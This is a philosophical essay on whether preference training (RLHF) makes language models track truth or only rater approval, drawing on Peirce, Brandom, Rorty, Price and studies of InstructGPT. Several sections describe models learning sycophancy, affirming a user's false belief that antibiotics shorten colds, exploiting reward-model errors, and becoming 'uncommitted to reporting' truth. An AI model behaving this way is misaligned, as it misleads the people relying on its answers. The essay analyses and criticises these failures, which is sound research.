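# Pragmatist and Consensus Theories of Truth and the Approval of Human Raters

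## The objection that approval is not truth, and the reply to it

The correspondence theory is a common first answer to what makes a statement true. It holds that a statement is true if it fits how things are. Pragmatist and consensus theories start instead from the people who make and test statements. A pragmatist theory explains truth by its role in inquiry and action, as the American philosophers Charles Sanders Peirce, William James and John Dewey did between the 1870s and the 1940s. A consensus theory defines truth as what people agree on, either in fact or under stated conditions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Pragmatic Theory of Truth* (2019), correspondence theorists tend to treat truth as a static relation between a statement and whatever makes it true, while pragmatists tie it to what people do when they solve problems, make assertions and investigate.

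Developers first train a language model to predict text, then use preference training to make it produce the kind of answers that human raters chose over others. Critics object that preference training makes a model's states track what raters endorse rather than what is true. A defender who holds a pragmatist or consensus theory can reply that if truth is just what people would endorse under good enough conditions, a model that tracks endorsement may be tracking truth after all.

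### How preference training works

The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used it to turn the language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT. The team hired 40 contractors as raters. The raters first wrote examples of good answers, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate these examples, producing a starting model.

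Suppose a user believes that antibiotics shorten a common cold and asks the model about taking some. The model produces two answers. One agrees warmly and wishes the user a quick recovery. The other explains that antibiotics act on bacteria and will not shorten a cold, which is viral. A rater prefers the first.

From many such choices the developers fit a reward model, a second model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, its score. The usual way to fit it is to minimize this loss, averaged over all the comparisons:

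$$L(\theta) = -\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x, y_w) - r_\theta(x, y_l)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the answer the rater chose, $y_l$ the answer the rater rejected, and $r_\theta$ the reward model's score. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns the difference between the two scores into the reward model's estimated probability that the rater would choose $y_w$. The loss is large when this probability is low and shrinks towards zero as the probability nears one.

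In the antibiotics case, suppose the reward model at first scores the correct answer two points above the warm one. It then gives the warm answer, which the rater chose, a probability of about 0.12, and the loss is about 2.13. Fitting raises the warm answer's score and lowers the correct answer's. Once the warm answer leads by two points, the probability is about 0.88 and the loss about 0.13. The only fact about the world in the formula is which answer the rater picked, so nothing in it refers to colds or antibiotics.

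In the last stage the developers optimize the language model against the reward model. The model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty holds the model near its starting point:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r_\theta(x, y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0\big)$$

The first term is the average score of the answers that the model $\pi$ generates. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the probabilities $\pi$ assigns to answers have moved from those of the starting model $\pi_0$, and $\beta$ sets how heavily that movement is penalized. The penalty is needed because a reward model is reliable only on answers similar to the ones raters compared. On very different answers, a high score may be an error that the language model has learned to exploit.

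The optimization stage uses no human labels. Ouyang and colleagues used about 33,000 prompts for the comparisons and another 31,000 for the optimization. They acknowledged that the result mostly reflects the preferences of their raters and researchers, not "any broader notion of 'human values'".

Developers had good reason to train models on preferences, because for some tasks nobody can easily write down what a good result is. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the method arose for such tasks, and gives the example of two short poems about an optimistic goldfish. There may be no fact about which poem is better beyond what readers prefer, in which case their choices capture everything the method needs to learn. Whether antibiotics shorten a cold doesn't depend on what readers prefer, but the method uses the same loss function for both questions.

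### The claim that provokes the objection

Some philosophers think preference training connects a model to the world more strongly than text prediction alone does. Coelho Mollo and Millière make the fullest argument for this in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (preprint April 2023, published in *Philosophy and the Mind Sciences* in February 2026). They ask whether anything inside a model trained on text is about dogs or uranium, or whether its internal states are only about patterns in language and readers supply the rest. They separate this question from whether a model has a mind or is conscious.

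Their answer draws on teleosemantics, a family of theories on which a state represents what evolution or learning selected it to carry information about. They require states to stand in the right causal and informational relation to something in the world, and to have a history of selection that has "endowed them with the function of carrying ...". They conclude that language models can meet both conditions.

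The first condition is easier to meet, because people who live in the world write the text, and so the text reflects the world. The links are indirect, but so are most people's links to quarks and ancient cities. For the second condition, Coelho Mollo and Millière rely mainly on fine-tuning, the further training that follows text prediction. In a summary for the Brains Blog, they argue that when training favours certain states because they make answers more accurate, success depends on the facts those answers are about. Training preserves the states that help the model answer truly because they carry information that matters to success. They also suggest, more tentatively, that text prediction alone may sometimes be enough, as when a model trained only to predict legal moves in a board game develops states that encode the board.

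This claim is about the function of the states, and a state can have a function even when it performs that function badly. A smoke detector with a weak battery still has the function of detecting smoke. So the fact that chatbots make mistakes is not an objection to the claim.

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) reach a similar conclusion in *Are language models rational?* by considering belief. They argue that beliefs are correct only if they are true. Falsely believing that you are head chef at a French restaurant is a mistake, while imagining it is not. By that test, a model trained only on text has no beliefs, even if it contains a detailed picture of the world, because the picture serves to predict text, and a simpler but false one might do that better. They say RLHF can change the standard that applies to the model's states, because raters can reward truthfulness. Those states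 may then acquire truthfulness as a goal and so become beliefs.

Both arguments apply only where training selects for accurate answers. RLHF directly selects for answers that score highly under a model of raters' choices. If raters ranked answers by truthfulness alone and were good at it, selecting for high scores would also select for accuracy, but the rater in the antibiotics case did not choose that way.

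### The endorsement objection

Florin Cojocariu, a master's student in philosophy at the University of Bucharest, comes closest to stating the objection directly. In *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, Cojocariu (2026) grants that training exerts real selection pressure, but argues that it selects for text that satisfies the evaluators. Teleosemantics became credible by explaining animals such as frogs, which the world itself selects, because a frog whose detector fires at pellets instead of flies goes hungry. In RLHF, a rater compares a text with her own beliefs, and the model receives a number. A bad choice by the rater has no comparable consequence in the world, such as making someone's cold last longer.

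Cojocariu wants more from this than the endorsement objection needs. He holds that reference requires an organism's own lived encounters with things, which would rule out language models however good their raters were. That is a much more contestable thesis, and the point about uranium and quarks tells against at least the part of it that rests on indirect contact. The objection can do without it:

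1. Preference training preserves those changes to a model's states that raise the reward model's scores for its answers.
2. Those scores predict which answers raters would choose.
3. Raters choose by what they believe and what they like, and in some cases they would make the same choice whether the claim in the answer were true or false.
4. States that a training process selects come to track whatever the process rewards.
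5. So preference training makes a model's states track what raters endorse, and not what is true.

To track something, in this sense, is to vary with it. In the antibiotics case, a rater who likes to see the user's belief confirmed would pick the warm answer whether or not antibiotics shortened colds. That choice does not track the medical fact, so a model trained on such choices learns to affirm what the user believes, even when it is false. Researchers call this tendency sycophancy.

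A teleosemanticist is likely to challenge the fourth premise. Selection usually works through intermediaries. Frogs' detectors respond to small dark moving things, yet many philosophers say that their function is to detect flies, because catching flies kept frogs alive. Perhaps approval is likewise the intermediary and accuracy is the function. This is a fair point where raters approved of an answer because it was true, but it doesn't apply to the cases in the third premise, where truth played no part in their approval. The conclusion in line 5 is therefore too strong if it means that a preference-trained model never tracks truth. It is right about cases where approval and truth diverge, because training then always rewards approval.

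The evidence on how often approval and truth diverge is mixed. Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. These large gains came from a procedure that included preference training.

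*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a result in the other direction for models trained towards immediate user satisfaction. The researchers varied whether the information given to a model was positive, negative or missing, and measured how closely its explicit claims matched that information. Cramér's V, which measures association on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by about half, from 0.575 before RLHF to 0.269 after it, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.278 to 0.334 for the drop.

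One finding complicates the objection as critics usually phrase it. The researchers also estimated the model's internal beliefs with multiple-choice questions, and these beliefs had not degraded in the same way. The model had become "uncommitted to reporting" the truth more than confused about it. This suggests that preference training can change what a model does with its information about the world while leaving the states that carry that information intact. Critics should then say only that training detached the model's *answers*, and whichever states govern the choice of answer, from the truth. That objection is narrower, but the person with the cold may still be misled.

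### The reply and its two premises

The reply accepts nearly all of this. It leaves alone the claim that the model tracks endorsement and disputes the contrast between endorsement and truth. It has two premises:

- **The truth premise:** a claim is true if and only if it would receive ideal endorsement, meaning that people would accept it under the ideal conditions that a given theory of truth names.
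- **The approximation premise:** rater approval, the choices raters actually make under actual working conditions, comes close to ideal endorsement.

From these it follows that a model which tracks rater approval comes close to tracking truth.

The argument needs both premises. With only the truth premise, truth is what people would accept under ideal conditions, but nothing connects those people with a contractor working through a queue of comparisons, so the model might be tracking something quite remote from truth. With only the approximation premise, the model comes close to tracking what ideal judges would accept, but a critic can still ask whether those judges would be right. That question makes sense on the correspondence theory, because a statement could fit the facts even if nobody, however well placed, could ever find that out.

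The truth premise means different things in different theories. In the simplest version, truth is whatever a community in fact agrees on, with no special conditions. For Peirce, it is the opinion that investigation would settle on if carried far enough. For the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, it is what people would agree to in a discussion free of pressure and manipulation. Hilary Putnam at one time identified truth with what people would be justified in accepting under ideal conditions. Crispin Wright has a related notion, the superassertible claim, which is justified now and would stay justified however much scrutiny and information were added. The more demanding the conditions, the easier it is to believe that meeting them is all there is to truth, but the harder it is to believe that raters meet them.

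Most versions of the reply do not make the warm answer in the antibiotics case true. People who had studied the trials and argued the matter through would reject that answer, so by the truth premise it is false. The defender and the critic agree that it is false, but they disagree about what its falsity consists in and what one rater's bad choice shows. The critic sees the choice as a small example of what preference training does. The defender has to treat it as an exception, in which approval fell short of the ideal, and hope that enough other raters choose better.

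That hope is reasonable if raters' errors are scattered, because a reward model fitted to thousands of choices will average out one rater's lapse of attention. But if most raters share a liking for agreement, the model will learn it like any other regularity in the data. Optimization makes this worse. A training process that searches for high-scoring answers will tend to find cases where approval and ideal endorsement differ, since bad answers can score well there. So "comes close" in the approximation premise has to mean that approval stays close to ideal endorsement on the answers the optimizer finds, not just in most cases.

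### What "endorsement" means, and what it does to truth

The reply looks easier than it is because "endorsement" can mean three different things. Actual endorsement is what a rater does when she picks an answer. Idealized endorsement is the acceptance people would give under the conditions a theory of truth describes, and perhaps nobody has ever given it. Predicted endorsement is a reward model's score. In the antibiotics case, the rater actually endorsed the warm answer, but well-informed judges would reject it. The reward model will also give high scores to warm answers that no rater has seen, such as answers about sinus pain or a sore throat.

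Predicted endorsement directly shapes the language model, but the theories that make the truth premise plausible concern idealized endorsement. The argument that models track endorsement, that truth is endorsement, and that models therefore track truth uses "endorsement" in two different senses. To connect them, the approximation premise must hold that the score approximates the raters' endorsement and that the raters' endorsement approximates that of ideal judges. Ouyang and colleagues offer some reassurance about the first approximation, since raters who had contributed no training data preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's at about the same rate as those who had. But agreement between two groups of contractors is no evidence that either group is close to ideal judges.

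A second ambiguity is whether endorsement makes a claim true or is only evidence that it is true. In an election under simple majority rule, getting most of the votes *makes* a candidate the winner, while a lead in the polls is only *evidence* that she will win. We can therefore ask whether a candidate who led the polls went on to win, but asking whether one who got most of the votes really won makes sense only if we doubt the count.

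The reply depends on truth consisting in ideal endorsement. Strictly, the truth premise is only that the two always go together, which a correspondence theorist could also accept, out of confidence that ideal investigators would discover everything. But the theorist would have to justify that confidence subject by subject, and the critic could keep asking whether ideal judges might be wrong about a particular claim. That question no longer arises if ideal endorsement is what makes a claim true. James was relaxed about whether usefulness explains truth or truth explains usefulness. In a passage quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that "it is useful because it is true" and "it is true because it is useful" mean exactly the same thing. A defender of preference training cannot be so relaxed, because the reply requires endorsement to explain truth.

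If endorsement is merely evidence of truth, the reply amounts only to the claim that raters are fairly reliable. The critic can accept this, since the objection was about the cases where raters are wrong. Better evidence than approval is also sometimes available. *TruthRL* (2025) describes a method that rewards truthfulness instead of approval, using questions with known answers and distinguishing correct answers from false ones and from admissions of not knowing. In one comparison, the rate of false answers fell from 43.5% to 19.4%. Someone who regards approval only as evidence of truth has every reason to prefer checks like that where they are available.

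Someone who accepts the truth premise can reply, without contradiction, that the known answers also came from people, who endorsed them after more careful inquiry than a rater has time for. But this reply concedes that whether people's endorsement counts toward a claim's truth depends on the conditions under which they give it, and the rater who preferred the warm answer was working under worse conditions.

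## Truth as the agreement people actually reach

The reply is easiest to complete on the theory that a claim is true if and only if people actually agree on it. Ideal endorsement is then the same as actual endorsement, so the approximation premise requires little more than that the reward model predict raters' choices well. But the theory also implies that antibiotics shorten colds if enough raters prefer an answer that agrees with a user who believes they do.

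The classical pragmatists did not equate truth with the agreement people actually reach. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Peirce, who wrote in 1908 that if truth consists in satisfaction, "it cannot be any actual satisfaction". For Dewey, truth in science meant "not just accepted beliefs, but beliefs accepted in virtue of a certain method". Even James, who came closest to equating truth with usefulness, added that he meant usefulness in the long run and on the whole. But a version of the view has since appeared as a theory about language models.

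### A consensus theory for chatbots

In *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024, revised 2025), Arai and Tsugawa build on inferentialism, the American philosopher Robert Brandom's theory of meaning. The theory explains what a sentence means by the inferences that speakers treat as good, so part of understanding "this is an apple" is being ready to infer "this is a fruit". They think the theory suits language models, which pick up such inferences from text without anyone programming in the rules of logic.

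Arai and Tsugawa argue that a text-only model has little contact with the world, only through its training text, feedback from raters, and conversations with users. People supply all three and can change them at will, so nothing guarantees that the model's output represents how things are. They conclude that a correspondence theory of truth is wrong for such a system. They also reject any theory that would make truth private to the model, because chatbots talk with people. That leaves a public notion of truth, which they find in the exchange between model and humans.

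Arai and Tsugawa then explain what makes a claim correct in that exchange. They say a correct claim is one that ought to be made, so the theory needs a source for the "ought". Brandom's *Making It Explicit* (1994) describes a tribe whose members beat with sticks anyone who enters a certain hut without showing the right kind of leaf. The beatings amount to a rule that nobody has stated. Arai and Tsugawa give negative feedback the same role, describing a rater's rejection of an answer as a form of sanction. They conclude that "truth is established in this interaction between the language model and humans", and extend the idea to training in which one language model rates another's answers without human involvement.

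Arai and Tsugawa move too quickly from the model's contact with the world to the nature of truth. Suppose a prisoner in a windowless cell knows about the weather only from what her guard tells her. The guard can make her believe anything he likes about it, but his agreement doesn't make her belief that it is raining true. Her isolation limits what she can find out, but whether she is right still depends on whether it is raining. Arai and Tsugawa have shown, at most, that a text-only model is in the prisoner's position.

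A rater's rejection also differs from the tribe's sanction. The tribe beats people only for breaking the rule, but a rater who compares two answers normally has to prefer one, even when both are true or both are false. If two answers about colds are equally accurate and one is better written, the clumsier one is rejected. If both are wrong, one of them is still preferred. So even if raters cared about accuracy above everything else, a rejection would not be a judgment that the rejected claim was incorrect.

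### Rainbow-coloured apples

Arai and Tsugawa illustrate the model's dependence on people with an example that makes a good test of their theory. Replace every occurrence of the sentence "Apples are red" in the training text with "Apples are rainbow-coloured". The model, they say, would probably come to believe that apples are rainbow-coloured. (Some apples are green, which the example ignores.)

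Most people would say the model has made a mistake, and would point to an apple as proof. On the consensus theory, whether it has made a mistake depends on what the raters do. Raters who have seen apples will reject the claim, so it will count as incorrect. The theory deserves some credit for this correct result. Bad text alone does not make a claim true on this theory, as long as later feedback corrects the error.

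But the consensus theorist has to say that the claim is incorrect because the raters reject it, whereas we would ordinarily say that the raters reject it because of the colour of apples. This difference matters as soon as the raters change too. Suppose they live far from any orchard and have read the same altered text. They approve of the rainbow-coloured answer, training reinforces it, and the model and its raters agree completely, even though apples are still red. On the consensus theory, they can't all be wrong, because being wrong means disagreeing with the group.

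Raters like these are rare when the subject is apples but common on other subjects. Most people know what antibiotics do only from what they have read or heard. If that information was wrong, they will pass the error on in their feedback.

A defender might reply that the altered text changes the language and not beliefs about fruit. If everyone began to use "rainbow-coloured" for the colour of blood and fire engines, "apples are rainbow-coloured" would be true, and agreement would have made it so. That is correct, but Arai and Tsugawa describe a different case. They change only one sentence, and in the rest of the text fire engines are still red and rainbows still have several colours. Someone who learned English from that text would learn the ordinary meanings of "red" and "rainbow-coloured", and would also pick up a false belief about apples.

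The remaining text helps the consensus theorist somewhat, because it presumably still contains remarks about apples as red as a fire engine, which conflict with the altered sentence. A community could notice the conflict and correct itself without looking at an apple. But someone who can alter one sentence can alter the others, until everything written about apples is consistent and false. The community could then discover the error only by looking at an apple.

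Arai and Tsugawa describe the case using a standard that their theory doesn't supply. They say that models are open to the truths of the world only through people, and that "these truths can be easily distorted by humans". People can distort a truth only if they can agree on something untrue. They also discuss hallucination, in which a model's output departs from actual facts, which is different from departing from what raters like.

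The theory may be intended to cover only a special kind of correctness that holds within conversations with a chatbot, and not ordinary truth, such as truth about apples. That would be consistent, but the theory would then be useless as an answer to the endorsement objection, which was about ordinary truth. The person with the cold wants to know whether antibiotics will help, not whether the answer was correct by the standards of the conversation that produced it.

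### Brandom on correctness

Brandom himself is more careful and separates two ways of assessing an assertion in *Objectivity and the Normative Fine Structure of Rationality*, the sixth chapter of *Articulating Reasons*. We can ask whether the speaker was entitled to make it, given her evidence and the rules of the practice, and whether things are as she claims. A speaker can make a false claim through no fault of her own. Brandom makes it a basic test of any theory of meaning that it can explain both kinds of assessment.

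Brandom compares "The swatch is red" with "I can now properly assert that the swatch is red". A speaker who may assert one may also assert the other, so the two would mean the same if meaning depended only on when people may assert a sentence. Brandom shows that they differ by asking what each rules out. "Rational beings never evolved" is incompatible with the second sentence, which requires a speaker, but compatible with the first. And if there is no swatch, but something is stimulating the speaker's optic nerve exactly as a red swatch would, then "The swatch is red" is false, although she may still be entitled to assert it.

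The same test works on raters. Compare "Antibiotics shorten colds" with "Raters approve of the claim that antibiotics shorten colds". If there had never been any raters, the second claim would be false, but this would make no difference to whether antibiotics shorten colds. What doctors know about colds counts against the first claim but not against the second. So the two claims differ in content. Philosophers with other theories of meaning might dismiss this difference, but Arai and Tsugawa can't easily do so, because they adopt Brandom's theory, on which what a claim rules out is part of what it means.

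They know that Brandom resists reducing norms to what people are disposed to do, and they quote his complaint that such accounts may lose the distinction between what is done and what is correct. Their answer borrows an idea from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. Members of a practice see themselves as following its norms, while an outsider can describe the same behaviour as a set of dispositions. This may well explain how a norm can exist in a purely physical world. It doesn't explain how a whole community can be wrong about apples, because the insider and the outsider are both describing only the community's agreement.

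Brandom thinks that norms come from social practice, so a consensus theory can look like a natural extension of his work. But in *Facts, Norms, and Normative Facts*, a reply to Habermas, he combines this view with realism about facts. He points out that there were facts even before anyone used concepts, including the fact that nobody was using them. In making claims, he writes, "we find ourselves bound beyond our ken, by how things actually are". A community gives things a limited authority over the correctness of what its members say. Tennis works in a similar way. People made up the rule that a ball landing beyond the baseline is out, and they could change it, but while the rule stands, the players' agreement does not decide where the ball landed.

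Whether Brandom has justified this combination is debatable. Habermas doubted that a purely social account could provide enough objectivity, and Brandom granted that there was plenty of room for argument. Arai and Tsugawa side with Habermas against Brandom's further claim that the world itself has a conceptual structure. But Brandom says that his recognition of independent facts comes from his social account. Arai and Tsugawa could therefore reject the conceptual structure and still try to keep the distinction between what a community takes to be correct and what is correct. If they kept it, they would no longer have a theory on which feedback establishes truth.

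Brandom also rejects the usual solution, which is to say that truth is what people would be entitled to assert under ideal conditions. He calls this strategy hopeless because, in his view, any description of the ideal conditions will either tacitly assume the notion of truth or be trivial. His objection challenges every more demanding version of the truth premise, but it doesn't support the undemanding one.

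### Rorty's two uses of "true"

Richard Rorty, who taught Brandom, looks like a better ally. He wanted people to stop answering to anything non-human, and he had little patience with truth as a goal beyond justification. *Is Truth a Goal of Inquiry?* (Rorty, 2010; first published in 1995) opens with the principle that what makes no difference to practice should make no difference to philosophy. Rorty then applies this principle to truth. If I doubt one of my beliefs, I can only look for more reasons for and against it, because I can't check its truth directly. So the distinction between truth and justification makes no difference to what I decide to do.

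Even if, as Rorty holds, checking for truth is only ever checking for justification, a rater's approval is not enough, because she can approve of an answer without any justification. A defender of preference training could use Rorty's view to argue that critics who ask for truth in addition to approval are asking for nothing more. But the rater who picked the warm answer may not have weighed any reasons for or against antibiotics. By Rorty's standard, the way to settle the doubt about her choice is to look for such reasons, which is what the critic wants.

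Rorty also never reduced truth to what his current audience accepts. According to Knowles (2026), Rorty's position in 1986 was that "true" is mostly a compliment we give to statements we agree with, but that it also has a cautionary use, as a reminder that we may change our minds when we meet future audiences. We use it this way when we say that a belief is perfectly justified but perhaps not true. Rorty thought that for any audience, one could imagine another that was better informed or more imaginative.

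On Rorty's deflated account of truth, a critic can say, "The raters all approved of the answer, but it may not be true", to warn us that doctors would reject it. This warning doesn't require sentences to correspond to facts, but it does require an audience other than the raters. The simple version of the reply can't accommodate even this notion of truth, because it identifies truth with the raters' agreement and so doesn't allow for another audience.

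The cautionary use may not be enough. Voparil (2026) quotes Habermas's objection that once we replace truth with what is valid for us, we can no longer explain why a speaker should seek agreement beyond her own group. If so, a developer whose raters are content would have no reason to consult a doctor. Rorty could answer that curiosity and the memory of past mistakes are reason enough, but appealing to past mistakes is awkward if a mistake is only a belief that a later audience happened to drop.

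According to Rydenfelt (2026), Rorty considerably changed his stance on truth when he responded to the philosopher Bjørn Ramberg's 2000 essay on him and Donald Davidson. Rorty still thought it a mistake to explain truth as accurate representation, but he conceded that he had been wrong to infer from this that true statements do not get things right.

### Price on disagreements that someone must lose

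The Australian philosopher Huw Price accepted Rorty's principle about practice but argued that truth does make a difference to practice. Price (2026) recalls presenting the argument at a 1999 workshop in Canberra that Rorty attended. He published it in 2003 as "Truth as Convenient Friction".

Price notes that speakers criticize each other for asserting what they don't believe, and for asserting what they do believe without adequate grounds. He imagines a community with only these two norms, sincerity and justification, and calls its members merely opinionated asserters. One member says that the river is safe to drink from, because she has drunk from it for years. Another says that it isn't, because he has seen dead fish. Both are sincere and have decent grounds, so neither has done anything wrong by the community's norms. They note the difference and move on, as we do when one person likes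 coriander and another can't stand it.

Real speakers differ because they have a further norm, under which a claim is at fault if things are not as it says, however sincere and well supported it was. Under that norm, at least one of the two speakers must be at fault. Each has a reason to find fault with the other, to ask about the fish, and to go and look at the river. Price calls this friction, and it is convenient because it makes people pool their evidence and settle disagreements. He argues that without it, conversation about matters of fact would be unrecognizable. So truth does make a difference to practice, and Rorty's own principle gives Rorty a reason to take it seriously.

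Price's argument concerns what speakers do when they treat one another as mistaken. He doesn't explain what makes one of them right, and he isn't defending the correspondence theory. *Truth's dialectical role* (2024) starts from Brandom's analysis of assertion and argues that to call a claim true or false is to acknowledge a speaker's authority or refuse to. On that account, Price's case fails against deflationism, roughly the view that there is nothing more to truth than the equivalence between a claim and the claim that it is true. The dispute matters less here, because on either account a speaker who calls a claim false is disagreeing with another speaker, who can reply.

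Raters can't answer each other back in the standard procedure. Suppose that 100 of them compare the two answers about antibiotics, and that 60 choose the warm one and 40 the correct one. Let $d$ be the warm answer's lead in the reward model's scores. The average loss is

$$L(d) = -0.6\,\log \sigma(d) - 0.4\,\log \sigma(-d)$$

and it is smallest when $\sigma(d) = 0.6$, which gives $d = \log(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$. That number is all that remains of the disagreement. It would be the same if all 100 raters were undecided and each picked the warm answer with a probability of 60%. It would also be the same if the raters had been choosing between two poems about a goldfish. Perhaps the 40 had read the trials and could have persuaded the other 60 in five minutes, but the score doesn't carry that information.

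Optimization then enlarges the majority's lead. If training reaches the exact optimum of the objective with the penalty term, it multiplies the starting model's odds between two answers by $e^{d/\beta}$. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a starting model equally likely to give either answer, the trained model is about 58 times as likely to give the warm answer as the correct one. It rarely gives the answer that 40 out of 100 raters preferred, although nobody has shown that those raters were wrong.

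The raters are not merely opinionated asserters, since some of them would argue if they were put in a room together. Pooling their choices treats them as tastes to be added up. This is reasonable for the poems, but for antibiotics it leaves out the step at which someone would have had to give a reason or back down.

Pooling judgments still averages out scattered errors, just as several imprecise thermometers give a better reading of the bathwater than any one of them. But someone who thinks truth consists in agreement can't defend pooling this way, because on that view there is no separate truth for the judgments to approximate.

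### Where agreement does settle the matter

Some questions are settled entirely by what people accept. If everyone in a village considers it rude to whistle indoors, then it is rude there, and the villagers can't all be mistaken about it. The same goes for much of word usage. "Awful" once meant awe-inspiring and now means very bad because English speakers use it that way. What a group finds offensive also depends fairly directly on how its members react. In these cases a consensus theory correctly explains what makes the claim true, and a model trained on the right people's approval could be tracking exactly what it should.

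But only the villagers' agreement can settle the village's manners. If 40 contractors who live elsewhere agree that whistling indoors is fine there, they are wrong, just as they might be wrong about its rainfall. At most, their agreement settles the etiquette of their own circle. So even on questions of custom, a model's raters can all approve an answer that is false. A developer who wants the model to be right about a community's customs needs raters who belong to that community or know it well. If they only know it well, their approval is again only evidence that the answer is true.

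A group's authority over its words and reactions does not extend to the things it talks about. English speakers once commonly called whales fish, and perhaps they used "fish" to mean just an animal that lives in the sea and swims. That usage could make the sentence "whales are fish" true, but it couldn't give whales gills. A group can likewise take offence at a remark that a politician never made. Its members are the authority on whether they find the remark offensive, but they have no special authority on whether the politician made it. Many will stop being angry with the politician when they learn that the quotation was invented, which suggests that they themselves took their reaction to depend on a fact that was not up to them.

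It is useful to ask whether everyone concerned could agree on the claim and still be wrong. This is hard to imagine in the village's case but easy to imagine for the colour of apples, the safety of a river or the effect of a drug, and it has often happened with drugs. Doctors bled patients for centuries and widely agreed that it helped.

Most answers that raters see contain claims of both kinds. The warm answer about antibiotics is friendly in tone, uses words in their normal senses, and makes a claim about medicine. Raters who resemble the user are close to the final authority on whether it sounds friendly, but they have no such authority on the medicine. But the rater gives one verdict on the whole answer, and the reward model learns from that verdict without any record of which part led to it.

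## What raters are asked, and what their choices reward

Every idealized theory of truth starts from someone's judgement that a claim is true and then improves the conditions under which she makes it, with more evidence, more time or better critics. The approximation premise therefore assumes that raters make such judgements, but a rater who compares two answers may never make one. She decides which answer is better, and accuracy is only one reason an answer can be better.

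Suppose that a rater gives each answer marks for accuracy, helpfulness and style, and that she cares about these to different degrees. She prefers answer 1 to answer 2 when

$$w_A\,\Delta A + w_H\,\Delta H + w_S\,\Delta S > 0$$

Here each $\Delta$ is answer 1's lead on one quality, and each $w$ is the weight she gives to that quality. Let the weights be 0.5 for accuracy, 0.3 for helpfulness and 0.2 for style. If answer 1 is one point behind on accuracy, two points ahead on helpfulness and level on style, the sum is 0.1, and she picks answer 1 even though it is less accurate, as she may well know. More time and better information would improve her marks but not change her weights, so ideal conditions would give us her ideal preference, not her ideal judgement about what is true.

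A defender of the reply can say that the ideal conditions include asking the rater the right question. That seems fair, but then it matters a great deal what developers ask raters, and why.

### Extension, evidence and authority

In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles a rater might have. On the extension model, raters apply the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to consider. The designers can overrule a rater if they think she got a case wrong. On the evidence model, her judgement gives the designers a reason to change their minds, as an expert's would. It may be evidence about a fact, such as whether a dose of medicine is correct, or about what some community thinks. On the authority model, raters have standing to decide how the system should behave because they represent the public. Coyne compares them to a small legislature, whose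 decisions bind even people who would have voted the other way.

The roles call for different raters and different questions, as this table adapted from Coyne shows.

| Role | Whom to choose | A question that suits the role | How to treat disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the designers do | "Which best fits company policy?" | As noise around the designers' view |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | "Given what you know, do you think that this model output is true?" | As a sign that somebody is wrong; a majority may be a good guide |
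| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | "Do you think that most people would find this offensive?" | As information about how the community divides |
| Authority | A random or representative sample | "Do you think the system should not be able to produce this output?" | As a conflict to settle fairly, perhaps by vote |

The authority model lets the raters' decision settle the matter, which suits the theory that truth is actual agreement. On the idealized theories, though, only ideal judges could settle whether antibiotics shorten colds, and a contractor's approval is at best a sign of what those judges would accept. So the reply needs the evidence model, specifically the version that treats approval as evidence about facts. Evidence about a community's views isn't enough, because even a perfect survey of what people now believe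 about antibiotics would measure only actual endorsement.

This is slightly awkward for the defender, who began by saying that endorsement makes claims true. The defender now has to agree with the correspondence theorist that the only endorsements used in training are testimony, and only as reliable as the people who give it. Coyne also applies the evidence model to questions of factual accuracy, reasoning that designers usually know no more about them than raters do.

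The extension model could serve instead only in a special case that Coyne allows for, where the designers want raters to track the truth. Those designers should pick raters for their knowledge rather than for agreeing with them, so in practice they would be using the evidence model. Ordinarily, the extension model adds another approximation, because raters have to match the designers and the designers have to match the ideal judges.

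The evidence model gives some support to majority rule. By Condorcet's jury theorem, if 101 raters judge a claim independently and each has a 60% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. But if each has a 40% chance of being right, the majority will be right only about 2% of the time. When raters are more likely to be wrong than right, adding more of them makes the majority less likely to be right.

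### What InstructGPT's raters did

OpenAI's InstructGPT project is the obvious example of actual practice, although it dates from 2022. Coyne classes it under extension and quotes the team's statement that "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". The team hired contractors through Upwork and Scale AI, screened them partly by how often they agreed with the researchers (with a soft cutoff at 75%), and answered their questions in a shared chat room.

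A rater ranked between four and nine answers to a prompt, and ranking nine answers produced 36 comparisons. A customer had usually written the prompt, and the rater had to guess what the customer wanted. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that this guess could be wrong.

When collecting the choices that shaped the reward model, the team told raters to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. A rater who preferred a helpful answer with a false detail to an accurate but useless one was following these instructions. For the final evaluations, the team told raters to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, "since this is what we really care about". But even these instructions weighed truthfulness against helpfulness, like the weighted sum above. Raters were to prefer the less truthful answer if it was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful, and not about a high-stakes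 matter such as medicine.

Raters in the evaluations also answered yes or no to whether an answer contained a hallucination, defined as information the model had made up in tasks such as summarizing a text. This is much closer to a judgement that a theory of truth could idealize, but the reward model learned from the rankings.

The raters who produced the training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues thought this quite high for such a complex task, and pointed out that researchers in an earlier project on summaries had agreed about 73% of the time. A separate group of raters, who had not gone through the screening, agreed even more often, at 77.3%, which suggests that the team had not produced the agreement by choosing like-minded raters.

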